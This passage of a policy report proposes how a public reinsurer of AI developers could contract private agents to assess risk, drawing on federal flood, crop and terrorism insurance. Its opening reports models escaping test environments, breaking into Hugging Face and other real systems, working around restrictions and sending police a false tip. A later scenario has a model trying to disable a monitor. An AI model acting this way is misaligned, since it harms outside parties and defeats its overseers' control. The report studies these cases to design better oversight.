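Several incidents in 2026 show how hard the first and last of these tasks would be for an outsider. On July 16 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an intruder had moved through its systems for most of four days. Five days later OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible. They had escaped a test environment and searched for the answers to a hacking test. Hugging Face asked for a full log of what the models did, but OpenAI had not agreed to provide one when CSIS described the case.

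Anthropic's models also broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for such cases and traced all four incidents to tests built by that partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

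No outside assessor could repeat that search by hand, because reading the transcripts at one minute each would take about 4,000 people a year. Random sampling wouldn't help much either, although FEMA can learn a good deal about common claims errors that way. If the incidents filled ten transcripts, a random sample of a million would have only about a 2 percent chance of including any of them. An assessor would need automated tools and the developer's permission to run them on its records.

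In September Anthropic published its own view of how serious the incidents were. It concluded that the models' actions were misaligned but narrow in scope, because the models kept trying to solve their assigned exercise and never tried to hide what they did. It also edited one transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. Anthropic released the transcript so that others could build on the analysis, but outsiders can examine only what the company chooses to release.

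On October 9, Anthropic disclosed more incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and in most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune reported that month that, in one of the cases, a Claude model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and the police later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident unacceptable.

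Nobody at the police department was likely to trace a spam message to an AI company's test. An assessor would probably have learned of the incident only after Anthropic found it and chose to report it. This reliance on self-reporting also makes incident counts hard to interpret, because a company that searches its records thoroughly will report more incidents than one that doesn't look. If the assessor raised the premium for every reported incident, the developer would have a reason to search less.

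Outsiders who can run the models themselves can find some problems without help. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs, according to CSIS. A small test can catch behavior that occurs in 8 percent of runs, but it will usually miss a failure that occurs once in a million uses, even though that failure may be the one that leads to a catastrophe.

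### How flood and crop insurance compare

Each of these tasks has a rough counterpart in the two federal programs.

| Task | For an AI developer | Closest task in flood or crop insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain records | Test results, incident logs and access controls | Companies check a building's details or a farm's yields |
| Test or inspect | Try to defeat the model's safeguards | Companies inspect fields and damaged houses |
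| Estimate losses | Judge the chance of events with few precedents | The government sets rates; crop insurers choose a fund for each policy |
| Set conditions | Decide which safeguards to require | The government writes the policy terms |
| Monitor | Follow new models and uses during the year | Companies mostly update records at renewal or each season |
| Investigate | Reconstruct a model's actions and the company's decisions | Companies adjust claims |

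The programs show how private agents check eligibility and handle claims, but they hardly test private risk assessment. The closest test is crop insurers' choice of fund, which involves a familiar risk. Decades of harvests and more than a million crop policies a year give the government a reasonable basis for its rates, although a drought can hit thousands of farms at once. AI has no federal rate table. If a flood insurer enters the wrong elevation for a house, FEMA can correct it and recalculate the premium. If two assessors put a developer's yearly chance of catastrophe at 1 percent and 0.2 percent, there may be no way to show which one made the mistake.

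One advantage of the small number of developers is that a public reinsurer could afford to examine each one closely and even pay for a second opinion, which FEMA could never do for every house. Reviewing five developers at $5 million each would cost $25 million a year, or about 1 percent of what crop insurers received in administrative subsidies in 2022.

Another difference is that AI developers and their customers buy many kinds of insurance, often from the same companies. Suppose an AI failure costs a group of hospitals $2 billion, and an insurer that sold them $300 million of cyber cover also handles the developer's claims for the public program. The insurer bears its $300 million if the hospitals set the system up badly, but if the model was defective, it may be able to recover that money from the developer, and so ultimately from the program.

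This resembles the dispute over wind and water damage after Hurricane Katrina, but the evidence is even harder to interpret. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes how a business might blame the developer while the developer blames the customer's setup. Trout and colleagues say that the two causes often can't be separated without detailed logs. The conflict of interest could also affect the assessment before any loss, since an insurer that hopes to sell a developer property or cyber cover has a reason not to offend it.

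### What insurers will cover now

Most large insurers are preparing to take on less AI risk. Standard wording that lets them exclude generative AI from general liability policies took effect in January 2026. More than 60 insurance groups have filed to use AI exclusions, and state regulators have approved over 80 percent of the requests, according to CSIS. W.R. Berkley's version excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose coverage just because a lawsuit alleges that AI was used.

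An insurer that files for an exclusion may not use it. AIG obtained the option but said it had no current plans to apply it. But the trend toward exclusions continued through the year. In August, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described insurers preparing to exclude AI risk. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) later reported a divided market with no clear standard. In November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) found exclusions spreading through general and professional liability policies. John Doyle, the chief executive of Marsh, a leading broker, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty", according to *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026).

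Some insurers, by contrast, are expanding their AI cover. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026. Specialist firms offer separate AI policies with limits of $25 million to $50 million, but developers need far more than that. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that it is paying from its own funds. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon has said the industry does not yet have enough capacity for companies that provide AI models.

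Two insurance law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, think the worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They note that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a separate market to develop, as one did for cyber insurance. They may well be right about everyday losses such as those from a chatbot's bad advice, but a public reinsurer would mainly deal with far larger losses.

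Insurers are holding back partly because they fear thousands of claims at once and partly because they don't know how to price the risk. Paying them a fee while the government bears the losses would remove the first concern, but it wouldn't teach them to price AI. Another reinsurance broker, Lockton Re, wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not currently model or price AI risks. In a 2025 survey by the Lloyd's Market Association, most answers were based on opinion, because insurers collected little data on how their customers used AI. A public reinsurer that hired insurers for their judgment would be paying for a skill that many of them are only starting to develop.

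### Would insurers do it well for a fee?

Weil's point about extreme losses suggests that putting an insurer's capital at risk may add little to its care. If so, a public reinsurer might do just as well by hiring the insurer to assess developers for a fee. The reinsurer would also choose and pay the assessor, so developers couldn't shop for a lenient one. There are so few developers that it could have a second team repeat each review. If an assessor skipped important work, the second team would have a good chance of finding out well before any disaster.

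A single assessor for the whole industry could also learn from every developer's mistakes. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) explains that insurers often have little reason to develop safety advice, because customers and competitors can copy it. The problem is smaller when cover is compulsory and there is little competition, as in American nuclear liability insurance. The Institute for Law & AI similarly argues that a developer pays the full cost of its safety research while its rivals share the benefits. An assessor working for the public program could share what it learned without worrying about losing customers, though it would have to protect developers' secrets.

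The UK institute's tests also support this case. The institute had no insured losses at stake, and it still found models acting without permission. Careful testing therefore doesn't always require money at risk, although a government laboratory with its own mission and staff may behave differently from a company trying to earn a profit on a fixed fee.

Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that insurers make money by measuring risk accurately. They cite Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers funded to study the fire hazards of electricity. Those insurers paid when buildings burned down, so their record is weak evidence of how an insurer would assess risk when somebody else pays. All three writers work for AIUC or advise it, and even they say that good risk models for the most advanced AI systems are still missing.

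More recently, cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of insisting on good security, according to a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff that CSIS discusses. Those insurers had their own money at stake. An insurer working for a fee would have even less reason to be strict, especially if it had only five clients, because refusing one could cut its income by a fifth.

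Trout and colleagues are more positive about cyber insurers. Among the 20 largest groups, the gap in loss ratios between the best and worst quartiles reached 74 percentage points in 2020, during a surge in ransomware attacks. Trout and colleagues attribute much of this gap to careful selection of customers and loss prevention. But ranking insurers by each year's results will always produce a gap, and some of it will be luck. The evidence would be more convincing if the same insurers had the lowest loss ratios year after year. They also cite a German survey in which insured businesses' cyber losses rose by about 70 percent over four years, while losses across the economy rose by 250 percent. Insurance may explain the difference, but safer businesses may also have been more likely to buy it.

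The objections are stronger if the public reinsurer plans to hire ordinary insurers and trust their judgment. Most of the arguments in favor depend on good access, technical staff, and a client that checks the work. A testing laboratory or an engineering firm could meet those conditions as well as an insurer, and it would have no cyber policies of its own to protect. Insurers would be more useful for estimating what a given disaster would cost and for settling claims afterward.

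## Drafting a servicing contract for AI reinsurance

In flood and crop insurance, the government sets policy prices, so its contracts with private companies mostly cover sales, paperwork and claims. A public reinsurer of AI developers would also be paying companies to judge how dangerous each developer is. It could borrow some clauses from the two federal agreements, but most ways of paying for good judgment would be untested.

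### Which jobs to delegate

The simplest contract would give one insurer every task, from testing models to settling claims and investigating incidents. The insurer would learn how its assessments turned out, and the public reinsurer would know whom to hold responsible. But the insurer would also be investigating its own mistakes. If it approved a developer's test environment and a model later escaped from it, the insurer's report would probably say little about what it had missed.

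The alternative is to split the work. A testing laboratory could examine the models, insurers could estimate what a given disaster would cost and settle claims, and a separate firm could investigate incidents. The public reinsurer would then need staff who can put the results together. If its staff can't explain a developer's rating without asking the agent, the reinsurer has delegated too much.

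### Who sets the price and who can refuse cover

If a developer's premium equals its expected loss, estimating its yearly chance of a $50 billion loss at 0.2 percent instead of 1 percent cuts the premium from $500 million to $100 million. An agent that sets the premium can respond quickly to a new model, but because it has no money at risk, it might choose the lower estimate to keep the developer happy. A flat government price for every developer would avoid that problem but give developers no reason to become safer.

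As a compromise, the agent could estimate the chance and size of a loss and propose conditions, while the public reinsurer used a published formula to turn the estimates into a premium. Officials could depart from the formula if they recorded why. Anyone later reviewing a low price could then tell whether it came from the agent's estimate or from an official who departed from the formula.

Refusing to insure a developer is more serious if cover is compulsory, because it could stop the developer from operating. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes requiring developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which many other products rely, to carry cover with high limits for specific catastrophic risks. Under such a requirement, the agent should only recommend refusals, a public official should make the decision, and the developer should be able to appeal. If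 the agent never recommends a refusal or a delay, and premiums stay the same when test results get worse, its assessments probably have little influence.

### How to pay for an assessment

Paying the agent a percentage of premium would work badly here. At 2 percent, the agent would earn $10 million on a $500 million premium. If its advice made the developer safer and cut the premium to $400 million, its fee would fall to $8 million. If it recommended refusal, it would earn nothing.

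A fixed fee for each assessment, payable whatever the agent concludes, removes both problems. The public reinsurer could reimburse unusual expenses separately, such as computing time for a large test. It could invite bids to set the fee, but a firm can bid low because it plans to do less work. Bidders should therefore have to list the tests they will run and name the people who will run them.

They should also state their expected profit. In 2009 GAO recommended that FEMA work out in advance how much of its payments to flood insurers would cover expenses and how much would be profit.

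Once the work begins, the public reinsurer should be suspicious if junior staff replace the experts named in the bid, or if reports mostly repeat the developer's own documents.

### How much of the loss the agent should bear

A 5 percent loss share would just cover the cost of the $5 million review in the earlier example, if the agent had $2.5 billion to pay its part of the loss. The federal terrorism insurance program leaves insurers a stake in a different way. Congress created it in 2002, after the September 11 attacks led insurers to exclude terrorism from commercial policies. Insurers must offer terrorism cover in many kinds of commercial insurance, and the government shares their losses from attacks that the Treasury certifies as terrorism. The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) gives the current terms:

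| Term | Amount |
|---|---|
| Deductible | 20% of the insurer's premium in the eligible lines in the previous year |
| Co-payment | 20% of the insurer's losses above its deductible |
| Trigger | No federal payments unless the industry's insured losses exceed $200 million in a year |
| Cap | $100 billion of insured losses a year, counting both private and federal payments |
| Mandatory recoupment | 140% of the federal payments that the Treasury must recover |

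Suppose an insurer collected $1 billion of eligible premium last year and an attack costs it $700 million. It pays the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, for a total of $300 million. The government pays $400 million.

The Treasury must then recover that money if the industry's own payments for the year are below a threshold ($58.7 billion for 2026). In the example, it would collect $560 million through a surcharge on commercial policies in the eligible lines. Customers pay the surcharge even if they didn't buy terrorism cover and their insurer received no federal money. Recoupment therefore protects taxpayers but doesn't reward insurers for being careful. Any incentive for care comes from the deductible and the co-payment.

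A similar surcharge might have more effect in AI because there are so few developers. If the government paid $10 billion after a disaster and recovered 140 percent of it from five developers in equal parts, each would owe $2.8 billion. Each would then have a reason to want strict assessments of the other four, though the developer that caused the disaster might be bankrupt.

The deductible would be harder to copy because it depends on all of an insurer's eligible premium, and terrorism accounts for only 1 to 2 percent of that. The insurer in the example might collect $10 million to $20 million for terrorism cover but has $200 million at risk before the government pays anything. A specialist AI insurer with $100 million of premium would have a deductible of only $20 million. After a $50 billion loss, its 20 percent co-payment would be about $10 billion, which it could not pay. An AI contract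 should set the agent's share as a dollar amount the agent can show it has.

Nobody knows whether the terrorism terms make insurers careful, because the program has never had to pay. It expires at the end of 2027. On June 29, 2026, the House voted 373 to 15 to extend it through 2034 (Hemenway, 2026, *US House Passes Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Backstop Through 2034*). The bill would also set deadlines for the Treasury to decide whether to certify an attack as terrorism and, starting in 2029, raise the minimum loss for certification from $5 million to $10 million (Congressional Record, 2026).

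The Senate passed its own extension to 2034 by unanimous consent on September 28. Hemenway (2026) reports in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* that the two texts differ, so the chambers still had to agree on one. When introduced in April, the US Senate's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026) changed only the program's expiry and recoupment dates.

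Neither the House bill nor the original Senate bill changes the deductible or the co-payment. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited* describes a proposed House committee amendment that would have raised the trigger to $250 million and shortened the extension to five years. The House bill includes neither change, so Congress seems reluctant to move more of the loss to insurers.

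### Three contracts for a $5 million review

A public reinsurer could also make the agent risk part of its fee instead of its capital. Suppose the fee for an assessment is $20 million, and the reinsurer withholds $10 million of it until another expert has repeated some of the work. The agent forfeits the $10 million if the second expert finds that the agent skipped the review.

The table compares this with a flat fee and a 5 percent loss share. As before, the review costs $5 million and cuts the yearly chance of a $50 billion loss from 1 percent to 0.8 percent. The agent receives a $20 million fee under all three contracts. Under the loss share, it also receives $20 million of premium, which equals its average share of losses after a careful review.

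| Contract | Agent's average gain if it does the review | If it skips the review |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | $15m | $20m |
| 5% loss share | $15m | $15m |
| $10m withheld, 25% chance of detection | $15m | $17.5m |
| $10m withheld, 50% chance of detection | $15m | $15m |
| $10m withheld, 80% chance of detection | $15m | $12m |

The flat fee rewards skipping. The loss share leaves the agent indifferent, so it would have to be slightly above 5 percent to encourage the review, and the figures leave out the cost of holding $2.5 billion of capital. Withholding part of the fee needs no such capital, but it deters skipping only if detection is more likely than not. If *H* is the amount withheld, *q* the chance of detection and *c* the cost of the review, the condition is

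*q* × *H* > *c*.

The chance of detecting a skipped review is the chance that the public reinsurer repeats the assessment multiplied by the chance that the checker recognizes the skipped review. If the reinsurer repeats 60 percent of assessments and the checker recognizes 80 percent of skipped reviews, the chance of detection is 48 percent, which is slightly too low. If the reinsurer repeated only 2 percent of assessments, roughly the share of claims that FEMA reinspected at ten flood insurers, it would have to withhold more than $250 million from the agent even if the checker recognized every skipped review.

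Mistaken findings also weaken the deterrent. If the checker wrongly accuses a careful agent 10 percent of the time, doing the review no longer guarantees the full fee, so the chance of catching a skipped review has to exceed 60 percent.

The fee does not have to be large. If the public reinsurer set it at $10 million and withheld all of it, the agent would face the same choice, but would have to finance the review until the money arrived.

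This contract is a proposal, but it resembles the repayment clauses in the crop agreement and the buy-back clauses in mortgage sales. If the public reinsurer withholds the money, it doesn't have to sue to get it back. But a default or a miscalculated crop yield is much easier to prove than a careless safety review.

### Which risks the agent can pass on

If the agent bears part of the loss, it will want to choose which developers' losses it shares. Crop insurers have that choice, and they give up most of their stake in the policies they expect to do worst. Given the same choice, a servicing agent for AI developers might keep its share of the losses for the three safest developers and give it up for the other two, where careful work matters most.

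The safest rule for the public reinsurer is to require the agent to hold the same share of every developer's risk. A more flexible rule would let the agent ask to pass on a developer, but the public reinsurer would treat the request as a warning. It would require a second assessment and an explanation from the agent before setting the premium. This approach is untested, and an agent that disliked the extra scrutiny might stop asking.

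An agent can also shed risk by buying its own reinsurance. After September 11, reinsurers reimbursed about two thirds of insurers' losses, which were roughly $59 billion in 2024 dollars. If an AI agent passed on two thirds of its 5 percent share, the $5 million review would save it less than $1.7 million. The contract should therefore specify the share the agent keeps after reinsurance, even though fewer firms will then be able to take the work.

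### Conflicts of interest

Many large companies own a captive, an insurer set up to cover its owner's risks. Captives take part in the terrorism program and collected about 5 percent of eligible premium in 2025. A drafter who copied that program's definition of an insurer could let a developer's captive assess the developer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes barring pure captives from providing the compulsory cover, and the same rule should apply to assessment.

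To limit other conflicts of interest, the public reinsurer could bar an agent from owning shares in the developers it assesses or selling them any other insurance. It could hardly stop a large insurer from covering businesses that use AI, so when one of those customers suffers a loss, a different firm should decide whether the developer was at fault.

Disclosure alone would be a weak safeguard, because with only five developers, a public reinsurer could never compare enough cases to spot a biased assessor. FEMA could have done so by comparing flooded houses.

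### Access to records

Trout and colleagues point out that a government that promises a backstop in advance can demand something in return. Access to the developer's records should be one of its main demands. Assessors should be able to read the original test logs and incident reports, in a secure room if necessary, even if the developer would prefer to provide summaries, which protect its secrets and cost less to prepare.

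The public reinsurer and its outside checker need the same access as the agent, or they can check only what the agent chose to write down. The agreement should also require the developer to keep a frozen copy of each model, with its safeguards and test environment, until the agent has received or forfeited the withheld fee. Otherwise, a checker who arrives six months late might find that the developer has replaced the model, much as reinspectors after Hurricane Katrina often arrived when cleanup and weather had changed the damage.

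Deadlines are the easiest part to enforce, because the public reinsurer can tell that a log is late without judging its quality. Incident reports need gentler treatment, so that developers keep looking for incidents. The reinsurer could penalize only those incidents that the developer knew about and concealed, and raise the premium only if a reported incident reveals a weakness that the developer doesn't fix.

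### Repeat assessments and bad judgment

The public reinsurer should choose and pay the checker, who should have no ties to the agent. Even then, a checker has a reason to find fault if it hopes to take over the contract, and a reason to be lenient if the agent also checks its work. Officials would have to settle disputes between the checker and the agent, so they need enough expertise to follow the arguments.

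The checker's instructions matter as much as its independence. FEMA's reinspections after Katrina often did not establish whether wind or water had caused the damage. A checker for AI reinsurance should have to answer specific questions, such as whether the insurer itself tried to defeat the developer's safeguards and whether the tests give similar results when someone else runs them.

Suppose the agent does everything the contract requires. Its staff run the tests, and the model twice tries to switch off a monitor. The staff decide that a fault in the test setup explains both attempts, and they estimate the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.2 percent when 1 percent would be closer. As a result, the premium is $400 million too low. The checker confirms that the agent carried out every step, and the public reinsurer releases the $10 million.

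A loss share would not readily expose the mistake either. Even if the true chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent a year, there is about a 90 percent chance that ten years will pass without one. An agent that sincerely believes the risk is small will also see little reason to spend more on reducing it.

Taking the fee whenever the checker disagrees would make things worse, because agents would learn to give whatever estimate the checker was likely to give. Three other methods are worth trying, though all are proposals:

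- Two teams assess the same developer without seeing each other's work, then explain their differences to the public reinsurer.
- The public reinsurer gives the agent a test system with a known flaw and sees whether the agent finds it.
- The agent forecasts events that happen often enough to check, such as whether outsiders will defeat a particular safeguard within six months.

A simple way to score the forecasts is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An agent that gave a 10 percent chance to something that then happened would score 0.81, while one that gave it 60 percent would score 0.16. The public reinsurer could use an agent's average score over many forecasts when deciding whether to renew its contract. An agent that forecasts ordinary failures well may still be poor at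 judging catastrophes, but bad forecasts of ordinary failures would leave the reinsurer little reason to trust its judgment of catastrophes.

### Ending the contract

A threat to dismiss the agent works only if someone else can take over. Another company or FEMA's own contractor can replace a flood insurer, but very few firms may be able to assess an AI developer, and those that lose the bidding might disband their teams.

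A long contract would encourage the agent to invest in staff and equipment, but it would make the agent even harder to replace. The public reinsurer could instead hire two agents on shorter contracts and assign them different developers, so that each could replace the other. Hiring two agents costs more and gives each one fewer developers to learn from.

Either way, the public reinsurer should own the assessment files and any test methods it paid for. The outgoing agent should have to help its successor for several months, and the developers' cover should continue in the meantime. The public reinsurer should also keep the withheld fee until the repeat assessment is complete. Otherwise, an agent that expected to fail could resign and collect the fee.

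If only one firm bids for renewal, or officials keep waiving penalties because they can't manage without the agent, the government can no longer credibly threaten to terminate the contract.

### Assessing developers directly

The government could avoid many of these clauses by assessing the developers itself. Five reviews would cost $25 million a year, which could instead pay for 50 specialists, or ten for each developer, assuming each specialist costs $500,000 a year including benefits and equipment. The contract with the withheld fee would cost up to $100 million for the same five developers, not counting any repeat assessments.

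The comparison assumes that the government could hire people as good as the agent's. AI companies pay leading researchers far more than ordinary federal salaries. Congress could let the public insurer set its own pay scale, as it has for some financial regulators, but higher pay would not fix slow hiring. A public insurer can run short of staff even for familiar work, as FEMA did when it lacked enough lawyers to monitor flood lawsuits after Hurricane Sandy. But the UK AI Security Institute has recruited a team able to find misbehavior in leading models, which suggests that governments can sometimes recruit the experts they need.

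Political pressure is a stronger objection. An administration might want a low premium for a company it favors, or a harsh assessment of one it dislikes. Delegation would put some distance between officials and the estimate, but the agent would still depend on the government for its next contract. Using private companies has not kept politics out of crop insurance, where Congress has protected insurers' income by law and then increased their subsidies. Publishing the pricing formula and recording every change to it would help whether or not the government delegates the work.

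Direct assessment clearly gives better access to classified information. Trout and colleagues suggest that the government could share summary scores from classified tests of whether a model helps people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, which no private evaluator could produce. Government assessors with the right clearances could see the details behind those scores.

Servicing agents would also keep what they learned. After 25 years of relying on private flood insurers, FEMA could not tell whether it was paying them a reasonable amount. The terrorism program has done better at building knowledge. Carpenter and colleagues argue that insurers and the Treasury learn how to think about unfamiliar disasters by repeating the program's loss-estimating exercise every year. The Treasury has also joined the National Science Foundation in setting up a research center to improve models of terrorism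 and catastrophic cyber risk. In the terrorism program, the government writes the scenarios and keeps the results, while insurers contribute their skills.

A public reinsurer could follow that pattern by judging the developers with its own staff and buying tests, cost estimates and claims handling from outside. It should also pay an independent laboratory to repeat some of its assessments, since officials can be careless or biased too. If the reinsurer can't recruit enough staff, it could delegate more of the work, but it would still need a small expert team to judge whether the agent had earned the withheld $10 million.
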